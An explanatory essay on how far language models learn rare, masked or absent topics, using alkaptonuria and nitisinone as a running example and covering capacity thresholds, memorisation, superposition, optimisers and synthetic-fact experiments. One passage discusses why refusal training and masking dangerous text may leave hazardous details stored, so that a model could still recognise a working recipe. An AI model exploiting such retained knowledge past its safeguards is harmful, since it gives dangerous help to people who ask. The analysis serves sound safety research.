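# Do neural networks learn the details of topics they rarely or never have to produce?

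## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by adjusting those numbers to fit a very large collection of text. The trained model can then continue a passage, answer a question or sort documents by subject. Unless it has a search tool, it relies only on what training left in those numbers. Some subjects fill millions of documents in the collection and others only a handful. Developers also keep some subjects out on purpose, or let a model read about them without training it to write about them. The question is how much detail the model holds in each case, and in particular whether a model that can tell what a text is about, but never had to produce such text in training, also holds the content.

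Alkaptonuria, for example, is an inherited disorder in which the body lacks an enzyme and cannot break down homogentisic acid. It affects one person in every 250,000 to 1 million, according to the European Medicines Agency's notice *First treatment for rare metabolic disorder alkaptonuria*. The medical report *A case of alkaptonuria presenting with unexplained dark-stained diapers* describes its telltale sign, urine that turns dark on standing, and a drug called nitisinone that slows the disease in adults. Suppose a model reads the sentence "The stain in the nappy had turned black by morning, and the laboratory found homogentisic acid." It may well label the sentence as being about alkaptonuria, but it might not be able to name nitisinone.

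### How a token teaches

Models handle text as tokens, which are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then compares this forecast with the token that actually came. The loss is the number that records how bad the forecast was. In the notation of Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, the loss at position *i* and the total for a text of *T* tokens are

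$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the text is "The drug that slows alkaptonuria is nitisinone", and treat "nitisinone" as one token for simplicity. If the model gives that token a probability of 1/1000, the loss on it is about 6.9. The loss is about 0.7 at a probability of 1/2 and zero at a probability of 1.

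The gradient measures how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Training moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text. Pretraining has no separate instruction to store facts, so a fact affects the parameters only to the extent that storing it, or something close to it, lowers the loss on some of the text.

Each token has two roles in this process. Consider the sentence "Adults with alkaptonuria take nitisinone, which lowers the homogentisic acid in their blood." The model first has to predict "nitisinone", which Yuan and colleagues call the word's target role. The model can then use "nitisinone" to predict later words, such as "lowers" and "homogentisic". This is its context role. In the formula, a token $x_k$ is the target only in the term $\ell_k$, but it is part of the context in every later term.

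The context role changes the parameters too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this visible by pretending that the model uses a separate copy of its parameters, $\theta_i$, at each position. The full gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with $j > i$ adjust it to improve later predictions. Training therefore adjusts what the model computes on reading "nitisinone" to help predict any later word for which that computation could be useful, even if the model is never trained to predict "nitisinone" itself.

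A word teaches a model different things as a target and as context. When a drug's name is a target, the model learns to get from the disease to the drug. When the name is context, the model learns to get from the drug to its effects, which doesn't require the first step because the name is already in the text when the model predicts the later words. The two can overlap, because a later sentence may describe the drug as a substance that inhibits a certain enzyme, and the words of that description are also targets. The formulas show where the pressure to learn comes from, but only training experiments can show how much of the content the model learns as a result.

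### Five situations that look alike from outside

Suppose someone asks a model how doctors treat alkaptonuria and gets no usable answer. Several quite different histories could lie behind that.

If the topic was common in the training text, the drug's name was a target many times, in many wordings and after many kinds of preceding text, so failure would be surprising.

A topic may have been rare in the training text. Researchers use "the long tail" to mean the many facts and subjects that each appear rarely, though Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that there is no agreed definition. They include rare entities, specialist fields, languages with little written material and history that has been little digitised. A model learns from each appearance of a rare fact in the same way as from an appearance of a common one, but there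 are fewer appearances. The fact's expected push on the parameters is proportional to its share of the text, and all the other text keeps moving the same parameters. Badhe and colleagues add that a model can often lower its loss on a rare fact with a generic continuation that fits many cases, such as "a special diet" for an inherited metabolic disorder.

The model may have been given text about the disease during training without ever having to predict it. Developers can arrange this with loss masking, which keeps tokens in the input as context for predicting other tokens but excludes their own prediction errors from the training loss.

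The topic may have been absent from the training data altogether. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that missing data cannot have affected the model's parameters, but that this guarantees nothing about its outputs, because models generalise. A model that was never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him. Likewise, a model trained on a lot of text about the chemistry of amino acids, and about a drug that blocks an earlier step in the same pathway, might work out a treatment for a disease that was not in its training data.

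Finally, the model may have learned about the treatment in the ordinary way, and its developers may then have trained it to decline such questions. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to calling such training "unlearning". They reserve the term for a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data. A refusal does not show that a model meets this standard.

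| Situation | Alkaptonuria in training | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Many passages, many wordings | Predicting the drug's name from varied run-ups, and using the name to predict what follows |
| Rare | A few passages | The same, but at a few places only; a generic guess costs little overall |
| Read, never a target | Passages present, their own loss masked | Using the passages to predict unmasked text after them; nothing for writing them |
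| Absent | No passages | Nothing about the disease; only general medicine that may bear on it |
| Learned, then refused | Passages in pretraining, refusals afterwards | At first predicting the drug's name, later declining to give it |

These distinctions are less clear in real training sets. A filter that deletes every article on alkaptonuria may miss a list of nitisinone's uses that mentions the disease, so the topic is rare in the training set when the developers believe it is absent. People also use "filtering" to mean both deleting text and masking its loss, although the model learns nothing from deleted text and still uses masked text as context.

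### Recognition, production and encoding

"The model knows about alkaptonuria" can mean at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement over rare subjects comes from confusing these meanings.

Recognition covers several abilities. A model may tell that the sentence about the blackened nappy is about alkaptonuria, treat the name "alkaptonuria" as familiar and an invented name as unfamiliar, or pick nitisinone as the right treatment from several options. Identifying the topic takes only a few telltale features, such as dark urine and homogentisic acid, and a model can know these without knowing the treatment. Picking the right treatment does draw on knowledge of it, but seeing the answer among the options helps the model.

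Production means giving the content without being shown it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares production with recognition using invented facts, so that earlier training can't affect the results. One such fact is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The question "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" tests production, which the paper calls generation, and "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" tests recognition, which it calls verification. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) makes much the same distinction between multiple-choice questions and questions that offer no candidate answers.

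The scores need care. Davidson and colleagues measure production as the average probability that the model gives the right answer. For recognition they use a weighted average,

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot P(\text{accepts the right answer}) + \alpha\cdot P(\text{rejects a wrong one}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. They then subtract whatever a model could score by always giving the same reply. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that says yes to everything already scores 0.9 and has recognised nothing. The choice of wrong answers matters as well. Rejecting "banana" as a treatment for alkaptonuria takes no knowledge of the disease, whereas rejecting a drug for a neighbouring disorder takes some. There is also a plain difference in how much information each task calls for: choosing among four equally likely options takes two bits, and naming one drug out of four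 thousand takes about twelve.

A model may have a fact stored even if it fails to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it first appeared in training. They cut off a Wikipedia text just before the answer and ask the model either to complete the sentence or to answer a question placed at the end of the same passage. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable replies to either task are right. The model isn't allowed to reason before answering, because the test is meant to measure storage, not inference. Their test for "knowing" a fact is stricter. The model must pass all four questions, two that give the first-named thing and ask for the second, and two that go in the opposite direction, with each pair using two phrasings. In the alkaptonuria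 case, a forward question would ask for the drug given the disease, and a backward one would ask for the disease given the drug and a symptom.

This definition is based on behaviour, and it can err both ways. A model might guess the ending from the hundred words before it, which is why Calderon and colleagues try to pick facts that nobody could guess. They also acknowledge that a model might store a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it on both tasks, so "not encoded" here doesn't necessarily mean that the fact is absent.

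A model could have one of these abilities without another. It could place the nappy sentence correctly but have no information about the treatment. It could choose nitisinone from a list of four but answer "vitamin C" without the list. It could complete a textbook paragraph with "nitisinone" when given the sentences that originally preceded the word, yet fail when a patient asks the question without that context. A model that has learned the sentence "nitisinone treats alkaptonuria" may name the drug on request but fail to connect a description of dark-stained nappies with the same disease. A model that reasons from the chemistry might also produce an answer that it never encoded.

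### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice partly because developers may want to keep a capability from forming. They may want a model that recognizes requests for dangerous instructions but cannot supply them. Deleting all the dangerous text from the training data risks losing that recognition too. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and proposes letting the model read such text without ever rewarding it for writing it. Whether that is safe depends on what the context role teaches. If the model learns only to identify the topic, the developer gets what they wanted. If it learns the details, they are in its parameters, and its failure to produce them is no more reassuring than a trained refusal. Recognition in the stronger sense could be a hazard by itself, because someone with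 four candidate recipes could use the model to pick out the one that works, even if it could not have written any of them.

The question also matters because people need to know whether a fluent answer on a rare subject reflects specific knowledge of it. Davidson and colleagues note that language models are becoming the default way to look up facts, and readers usually see the answer but not the training history. Suppose a patient asks about alkaptonuria, and the model correctly describes the dark urine, then recommends limiting protein. The review *Inborn Errors of Amino Acid Metabolism Revisited* gives moderate protein restriction as a treatment in childhood, so the advice has some basis. But a model could give that advice having learned only that alkaptonuria is a disorder of amino acid metabolism, and it would then recommend the same for other such disorders. The accurate description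 of the symptoms may make the recommendation seem better informed than it is, and even a correct recommendation of this kind reveals little about whether the model has learned anything specific to alkaptonuria.

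## Theory: when storing rare material is worth a model's capacity

If a model answers "a special diet" whenever it is asked how to treat an inherited metabolic disorder, it misses nitisinone, a drug for alkaptonuria. This adds very little to its loss if alkaptonuria rarely comes up. Storing the drug's name would remove that small loss but use capacity that could hold something more useful. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this trade-off that gives a threshold frequency, the share of the training data below which a model of a given size does not learn a fact.

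### A learner with a limited number of bits

Real training depends on many details, so Gu and colleagues replace it with an idealised "optimal bounded-capacity learner". This is the procedure that reaches the lowest average loss on new text while storing at most $M$ bits about the data.

To say what "bits about the data" means, they imagine that the world could have turned out in many ways. A person was born in 1996 in one version and in 1999 in another. A hidden variable $\theta$ records which version is the real one, and so fixes the distribution of text, $\mathcal{D}_\theta$. A learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ reads text from that distribution and returns a model, $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_\theta)$. The capacity it uses is the mutual information $I$ between the model and the distribution, which measures how far someone could narrow down the version of the world by inspecting the finished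 model. The lowest loss within a budget of $M$ bits is then

$$F(M) = \inf_{\mathcal{A}} \left\{ \text{average loss of } \mathcal{A} \;:\; I(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_\theta); \mathcal{D}_\theta) \le M \right\},$$

where "inf" stands for the lowest value that any procedure can reach or approach. A model with $N$ parameters of $b$ bits each can't hold more than $bN$ bits, and in practice it holds far fewer.

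Suppose first that the training data contain nothing but a thousand unrelated facts, each naming one drug out of 4,096 equally likely ones. Picking out one of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so the facts hold 12,000 bits in total. Each fact comes up with the same probability $p$. Gu and colleagues take logarithms to base 2, so the loss is in bits too, and a model that knows nothing about a fact has a loss of 12 whenever that fact comes up. If the model stores one bit about it, enough to rule out half the drugs, the loss drops to 11. One stored bit therefore lowers the average loss by $p$, whichever fact it concerns. Their Theorem 4.2 gives the general result:

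$$F(M) = C + p \cdot \max\{H_{\text{tot}} - M,\, 0\}.$$

$H_{\text{tot}}$ is the total information in the facts, here 12,000 bits, and $C$ is the loss that remains once the model has stored all of them. A learner with 6,000 bits removes half of the avoidable loss. There is no threshold in this case, and a small model stores less than a large one. The theorem doesn't determine how the learner divides its bits among the facts, because five hundred fully known answers and a thousand half-known ones give the same average loss.

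### Competition from other text

Real training sets mix such facts with much more ordinary text. Let $r$ be the mixing ratio, the share of the data that consists of facts; the rest is web text. Gu and colleagues compare the learner's task to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag that has a weight limit with divisible goods, such as flour and spices. The best method is to start with the goods worth most per unit of weight. In training, bits of the model's capacity take the place of weight, and the value of a bit is how much it lowers the overall loss.

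Using one bit of capacity to store the facts lowers the overall loss by $rp$, while using it for web text lowers the loss by $(1-r)\cdot(-F_2'(M))$, where $F_2(M)$ is the lowest loss on web text that $M$ bits allow and $-F_2'(M)$ is the rate at which that loss falls as $M$ grows. Each bit used for the facts lowers the loss by the same amount until all the facts are stored. Web text has diminishing returns, because early bits can store patterns that help almost everywhere and later ones only patterns that help occasionally.

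A small model does best to spend all its capacity on web text. In larger models, another bit spent on web text brings less benefit, and at some size that benefit falls to $rp$. From that size on, every additional bit goes to the facts until the learner has stored them all, and any further capacity goes to web text again. Formally, if $-F_2'(M)$ falls steadily as $M$ grows and $M_0$ is the capacity at which it reaches $\frac{r}{1-r}\,p$, then an optimal learner with $M \le M_0$ does no better on the facts than guessing, and one with $M \ge M_0 + H_{\text{tot}}$ has learned them perfectly (Theorem 4.3).

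This change is more abrupt when the facts are small relative to the model. If $M_0$ were 100 million bits, the model would go from knowing none of the thousand drug facts to knowing all of them while its capacity grew by about 0.01%. A model a tenth of that size would have room for the facts many times over, but using the same bits for web text would reduce its loss more.

### The threshold frequency

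To find where the threshold lies, Gu and colleagues use a regularity called a scaling law. The loss of language models usually falls as a power of their size, so they write

$$F_2(M) = C + A\,M^{-\alpha}, \qquad -F_2'(M) = \alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the exponent of the scaling law for web text. A single fact's frequency in the whole mixture is $f = rp$. Setting the worth of a bit of the fact equal to that of a bit of web text, and treating $1-r$ as roughly 1 because the facts are a small share of the data, gives

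$$f_{\text{thres}} \approx \alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

The exponent is $\alpha+1$ instead of $\alpha$ because rare material is compared with the next bit of web text, and the value of that bit depends on the slope of the loss curve, not its height.

Suppose that using one more bit of a model's capacity for web text would reduce its loss by 3 bits per billion tokens. One drug fact comes up ten times per billion tokens and another comes up once. Storing a bit of the more common fact reduces loss by 10 bits per billion tokens, so it is worth storing. Storing a bit of the rarer fact reduces loss by only 1, so the model reaches a lower loss if it guesses that answer and uses the bit for web text. The order is the same for a whole 12-bit answer. Twelve bits of capacity reduce loss by 120 bits per billion tokens when used for the more common fact, about 36 when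 used for web text, and 12 when used for the rarer fact.

Gu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the loss on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and found $\alpha \approx 0.283$. At that value, giving the model ten times the capacity lowers the threshold by a factor of $10^{1.283}$, or about 19, and the next bit of capacity spent on web text saves only about 0.16 bits per billion tokens.

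| What one more bit is spent on | Bits saved per billion tokens, original model | Bits saved per billion tokens, ten times the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3 | 0.16 |
| A fact that comes up 10 times per billion tokens | 10 (stored) | 10 (stored) |
| A fact that comes up once per billion tokens | 1 (not stored) | 1 (stored) |
| A fact that comes up once per 10 billion tokens | 0.1 (not stored) | 0.1 (not stored) |

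The figures for web text in the original model and for the facts are invented, but the factor of 19 follows from the fitted exponent of 1.283. When Gu and colleagues measured the threshold directly in models trained on made-up biographies, they found an exponent of 1.152, which gives a 14-fold drop instead.

The formula uses a fact's share of the data, not the number of times the fact appears. Training twice as long on the same mixture doubles every fact's exposures but leaves its share unchanged, so in this theory longer training doesn't help a fact below the threshold. Deleting half of the facts while keeping the mixing ratio the same doubles the share of each remaining fact and might raise it above the threshold.

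A fact's frequency here means how often the model has to predict it, so mentions of nitisinone that a developer has masked from the loss don't count.

### Why it can pay to fit something seen once

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model may need to store material that appears only once in the data to reach the best possible accuracy, although the knapsack account makes such storage look wasteful. He was trying to explain why image classifiers fit almost all of their training labels, including those of very odd pictures, when the standard theory of learning treated such fitting as a fault.

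In Feldman's model, a class like "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, for example different species seen from different angles and in different light. A few of these are common, and a long tail of them is rare. In a training set of $n$ pictures, some subpopulations will appear exactly once, and the rest of the data may not show how to label such a picture. Fitting it is worthwhile if its subpopulation has a frequency of around $1/n$, because similar pictures are likely to turn up later and fitting this one will help the model label them. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, fitting the picture gains almost nothing. One picture isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to fit all such pictures to avoid missing the useful ones.

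Feldman put a number on the cost of not doing so:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{once-seen examples the model gets wrong}],$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2(1-q)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)^{n-1}]}.$$

$q$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ amounts to the average frequency of those that appear exactly once in $n$ examples. Feldman calculated it for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, with the $i$-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Each example that the learner fails to fit then lowers accuracy by at least about $0.47/n$, about five times the reduction if every such example came from the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the examples appear only once. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable,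 which is about 15%.

This is compatible with a threshold, because Feldman calculates what a rare example is worth and Gu and colleagues calculate how much capacity storing it takes. In both accounts the worth is proportional to frequency. Feldman's optimal learner has unlimited storage, so it stores anything with a positive expected worth. When storage is limited, a rare example has to be worth more than whatever else the same bits could hold, and a model that leaves it out loses accuracy as Feldman describes. He similarly concludes that compressing a model or otherwise limiting its memorisation lowers its accuracy, and that the loss can fall disproportionately on rarer subgroups.

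The limit is much more likely to matter for language models than for the classifiers he considered, which had more parameters than training examples. Gu and colleagues, for instance, trained models with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, or about 78 tokens per parameter.

Feldman's result also concerns labels. By his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it is much more likely to get that label right when the example is in the training data than when it isn't. A model can memorise that an odd picture shows a bird without being able to redraw the picture. For the nappy sentence, his argument would justify storing enough to label it as alkaptonuria, but it doesn't address whether to store the treatment. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more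 typical datasets. Memorisation may also have benefits that Feldman didn't count. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of them, which would make each one worth more than its frequency suggests.

### Storing more things than there is room for

The knapsack model measures capacity in bits but doesn't specify how a network stores them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied how small networks represent many things at once, and its results suggest that what happens to rare material is less clear-cut than in the knapsack model.

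A "feature" here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular famous person in a text. A network represents each feature as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions depends on the network's width. If all these directions were at right angles to each other, the network could represent only as many features as the space has dimensions. In superposition, the network represents more features by letting their directions overlap. As a result, when one feature is present, the network also faintly registers others that are absent.

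Their toy network squeezes a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, into a smaller number of dimensions and tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$, and its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. Each feature has an importance $I_i$, the weight of errors on that feature in the loss, and a sparsity, the probability that the feature is absent from a given input. In a simpler version without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

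$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows as directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the interference from overlap always outweighs the benefit, so the network represents only its most important features.

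With the ReLU, sparsity makes sharing a dimension more worthwhile. A network with one dimension for two features can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can point them in opposite directions along the same line. Sharing works when only one feature is present, because its trace on the other is negative and the ReLU removes it. Sharing fails when both are present, which happens in one input in ten thousand if each feature independently appears in one in a hundred.

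A network can therefore drop a feature, store it in overlap with others or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues show all three outcomes with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features are almost always present, the two most important get a dimension each and the network drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, the top four share the two dimensions in opposing pairs, and the network drops only the least important. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

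A rare feature seldom matters, so a network gains little from representing it, but it also seldom interferes with the features that share its dimensions. This overlap is a reason to expect gradual degradation as a network takes in more features than it has dimensions, since it can keep the rare ones in a form that is harder to read out instead of losing them. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by treating recall as a signal-to-noise problem, in which a topic's frequency sets the signal and the model's size sets the noise.

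The toy networks themselves change less gradually, however. When Elhage and colleagues varied a feature's importance and sparsity, they found sharp transitions between dropping it, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) show how cut-offs and overlap can occur in the same system. They trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 present at a time, and varied its width. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one well represented and the other barely represented, even when all features were equally common. When some features were rarer than others, the rarer ones were more likely to be missing. Above a critical width, which grows roughly as $\bar{E}\log(n/\bar{E})$ for $\bar{E}$ features present at a time out of $n$, the network represents every feature. The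 remaining loss then comes from overlap and is inversely proportional to width. The critical width is larger when feature frequencies are more unequal.

### Cut-off or gradual decline

Whether theory implies a cut-off or a gradual decline depends largely on whether the first bit spent on a fact is worth more than the last. Gu and colleagues give every bit of a fact the same value, so the best allocation stores the fact either in full or not at all. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) considers the more general case, in which a feature can receive any fraction of a dimension and each additional amount may be worth less than the one before. The best allocation gives each feature capacity until the value of adding a little more falls to a level common to all features. A feature gets nothing only if even the first small amount is worth less than that level. Features between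 those that get nothing and those that get a full dimension receive part of one, and a partly stored fact would show up as a weak or unreliable answer.

The two accounts differ on whether a model could recognize the treatment for alkaptonuria if that fact were slightly too rare for it to produce. If the cut-off is sharp, the model has stored nothing specific about the treatment, and listing nitisinone among four options won't help. If the model has stored the fact in part, even a little information could be enough to pick nitisinone from the four options but not to name it unprompted.

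A smooth curve for a whole subject can't settle which account is right, because a subject contains facts of many frequencies. As a model grows, these facts cross the threshold one after another, so the average rises smoothly even if the model learns each fact abruptly. The scaling law for web text might arise in the same way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that in toy networks with little overlap, the loss is well described by the total frequency of the features the network leaves out. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and a network keeps the top $k$. The total frequency of the features it leaves out then follows a smooth power law, roughly $k^{-\alpha}$, while the rarest feature it keeps has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If capacity is proportional to $k$, the frequency of that rarest feature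 follows the threshold formula. With a lot of overlap, the paper finds that networks represent all the features and that almost none of the remaining loss comes from missing ones.

Smith and colleagues cite measurements on four families of openly available language models that point to heavy overlap among the vectors the models use to represent things. But a fact such as "nitisinone treats alkaptonuria" is a link between two things, and a model might represent both the drug and the disease and still lack the link. Elhage and colleagues also say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from the networks they studied.

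### Where the assumptions give way

The threshold formula describes a learner that has reached the best possible allocation. Actual training stops after a fixed amount of text, and gradient descent may be unable to reach that allocation. A model may lack a fact that is common enough to be worth storing because training ended too soon. It may also briefly retain a fact that is too rare to be worth storing. For example, just after training on a passage about nitisinone, its parameters may favour the right answer until training on other text moves them back. The theory omits both effects because it doesn't model time. In small models trained on artificial biographies, the measured exponent was 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283. This suggests that the effects don't hide the predicted pattern in such models, though it is only one comparison.

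Gu and colleagues also assume that neither the web text nor the other facts help to predict a given fact. This suits invented biographies, where a person's birthplace is unrelated to anything else, but it describes medicine poorly. Suppose that general biochemistry, which a model needs for thousands of other passages, narrows the possible drugs for alkaptonuria from 4,096 to eight. The biochemistry then supplies nine of the twelve bits needed to identify the drug, and it is worth storing because it improves predictions on all the text that uses it. Only the remaining three bits are specific to alkaptonuria, so only their storage has to be justified by the few passages about the disease.

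A model whose threshold lies above that frequency would then know only what kind of drug to expect. It would name the right one about one time in eight, and could easily beat chance on a multiple-choice test if the wrong options came from outside the eight. The theory is therefore best read as applying to details a model can't work out from the rest of what it knows. Gu and colleagues make a related concession about mixed sources such as Wikipedia, where facts differ in difficulty and may have different thresholds. They expect clean jumps for individual pieces of knowledge in such a source, but not for the source as a whole.

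The theory's remaining assumption is that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters, makes no difference because all optimisers eventually reach the same best allocation. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) show in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that the choice strongly affects how fast a model learns rare things. They compared plain gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient, with Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens to be predicted into ten groups by frequency. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare tokens, while Adam made progress on every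 group.

A deliberately simple example shows why. Give each class of token $k$ its own parameter $w_k$, with a best value of zero, and weight its loss by its frequency $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent leaves

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

With a step size of 1, a class that makes up a tenth of the data closes half the distance in about seven steps. A class that makes up one ten-thousandth needs about 6,900. A much larger step would speed up the rare class but make the common ones unstable. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, which cancels $\pi_k$ and largely avoids the problem. Kunstner and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the loss on class $k$ shrinks only as $1/(\pi_k t)$, so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under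 sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the loss shrinks exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

The effect also appears with images. The researchers took a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping a barcode on copies of existing pictures. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam progressed on both halves. The effect persisted when every step used all the data, so it doesn't come from random batches missing rare examples. But imbalance alone isn't enough to slow gradient descent. If the examples have almost nothing in common, the model learns each one separately and frequency stops mattering.

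Adam does not fully remove the disadvantage of rare facts. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes models trained on questions about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Plain gradient descent did poorly on the rare individuals, and Adam did clearly better. Muon, a newer optimiser, did substantially better than Adam on the rare individuals and matched it on the common ones. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text with different optimisers, could therefore differ in how many rare facts they have learned when training stops.

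These results don't refute the threshold. Kunstner and colleagues studied how quickly models fit their training data, mostly in settings where a model had room to fit all of it, whereas the threshold comes from a shortage of room. Their classes are also individual tokens, but the answer to a rare fact may be a common token, such as "protein" in a sentence about alkaptonuria. They suggest, but did not test, that rare sentences and rare underlying rules might cause similar trouble. The results do show that a model could lack a fact either because it has too little capacity or because it has made too little progress in training. Longer training or a better optimiser should help if the model was merely slow to learn the fact, but not if it used its capacity for web text instead.

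## Training experiments: how often a fact must appear before it is learned

To tell whether a model lacks a fact because it has too little capacity or too little training, a researcher needs to know how often the fact appeared in the training data. This is hard to measure in ordinary text. Many pages mention the disease alkaptonuria without mentioning its treatment, nitisinone, so counting pages about the disease overstates the exposures to its treatment. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that such overcounting may be why models seem to learn facts more slowly in studies of ordinary text than in controlled experiments. Researchers therefore often train models on made-up facts, usually biographies of people who don't exist.

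### Counting the bits in an invented life

A typical biography records that Anya Briar Forger was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Meta. A program picks each detail at random from a fixed list and puts it into a sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains that nobody can derive one of these facts from another, so a right answer shows recall rather than reasoning. The experimenters also control how often each person appears and how the facts are worded.

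Random choice makes the information countable as well. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave each person one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns. Picking out one combination takes 47.6 bits. They measured the model's loss on these details and on the names, and left out the stock phrases around them, which a model can predict without knowing anything about the person. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

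$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}.$$

$N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details. $p_1$ is the average loss on a name, and $p_2$ is the average total loss on one person's details. The losses use natural logarithms, so $e^{p_2}$ is in effect the number of combinations the model has not ruled out. If the model has learned nothing about the details, all $S_0$ combinations remain and the right-hand term is zero. If it has learned them perfectly, only one remains and the term contributes 47.6 bits per person. Partial learning also counts, so a model that has narrowed a birth date down to two possibilities has learned about 15 of that date's 16 bits.

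Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures per person, the best models stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storing the names and details of 100,000 people, which hold about 5.8 million bits, would thus take a model of roughly 3 million parameters with 1,000 exposures and roughly 6 million with 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain.

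Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each string carried 704. They calculated how much a model had stored by taking the total information in the strings and subtracting the bits still needed to encode them using the model's predictions. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off.

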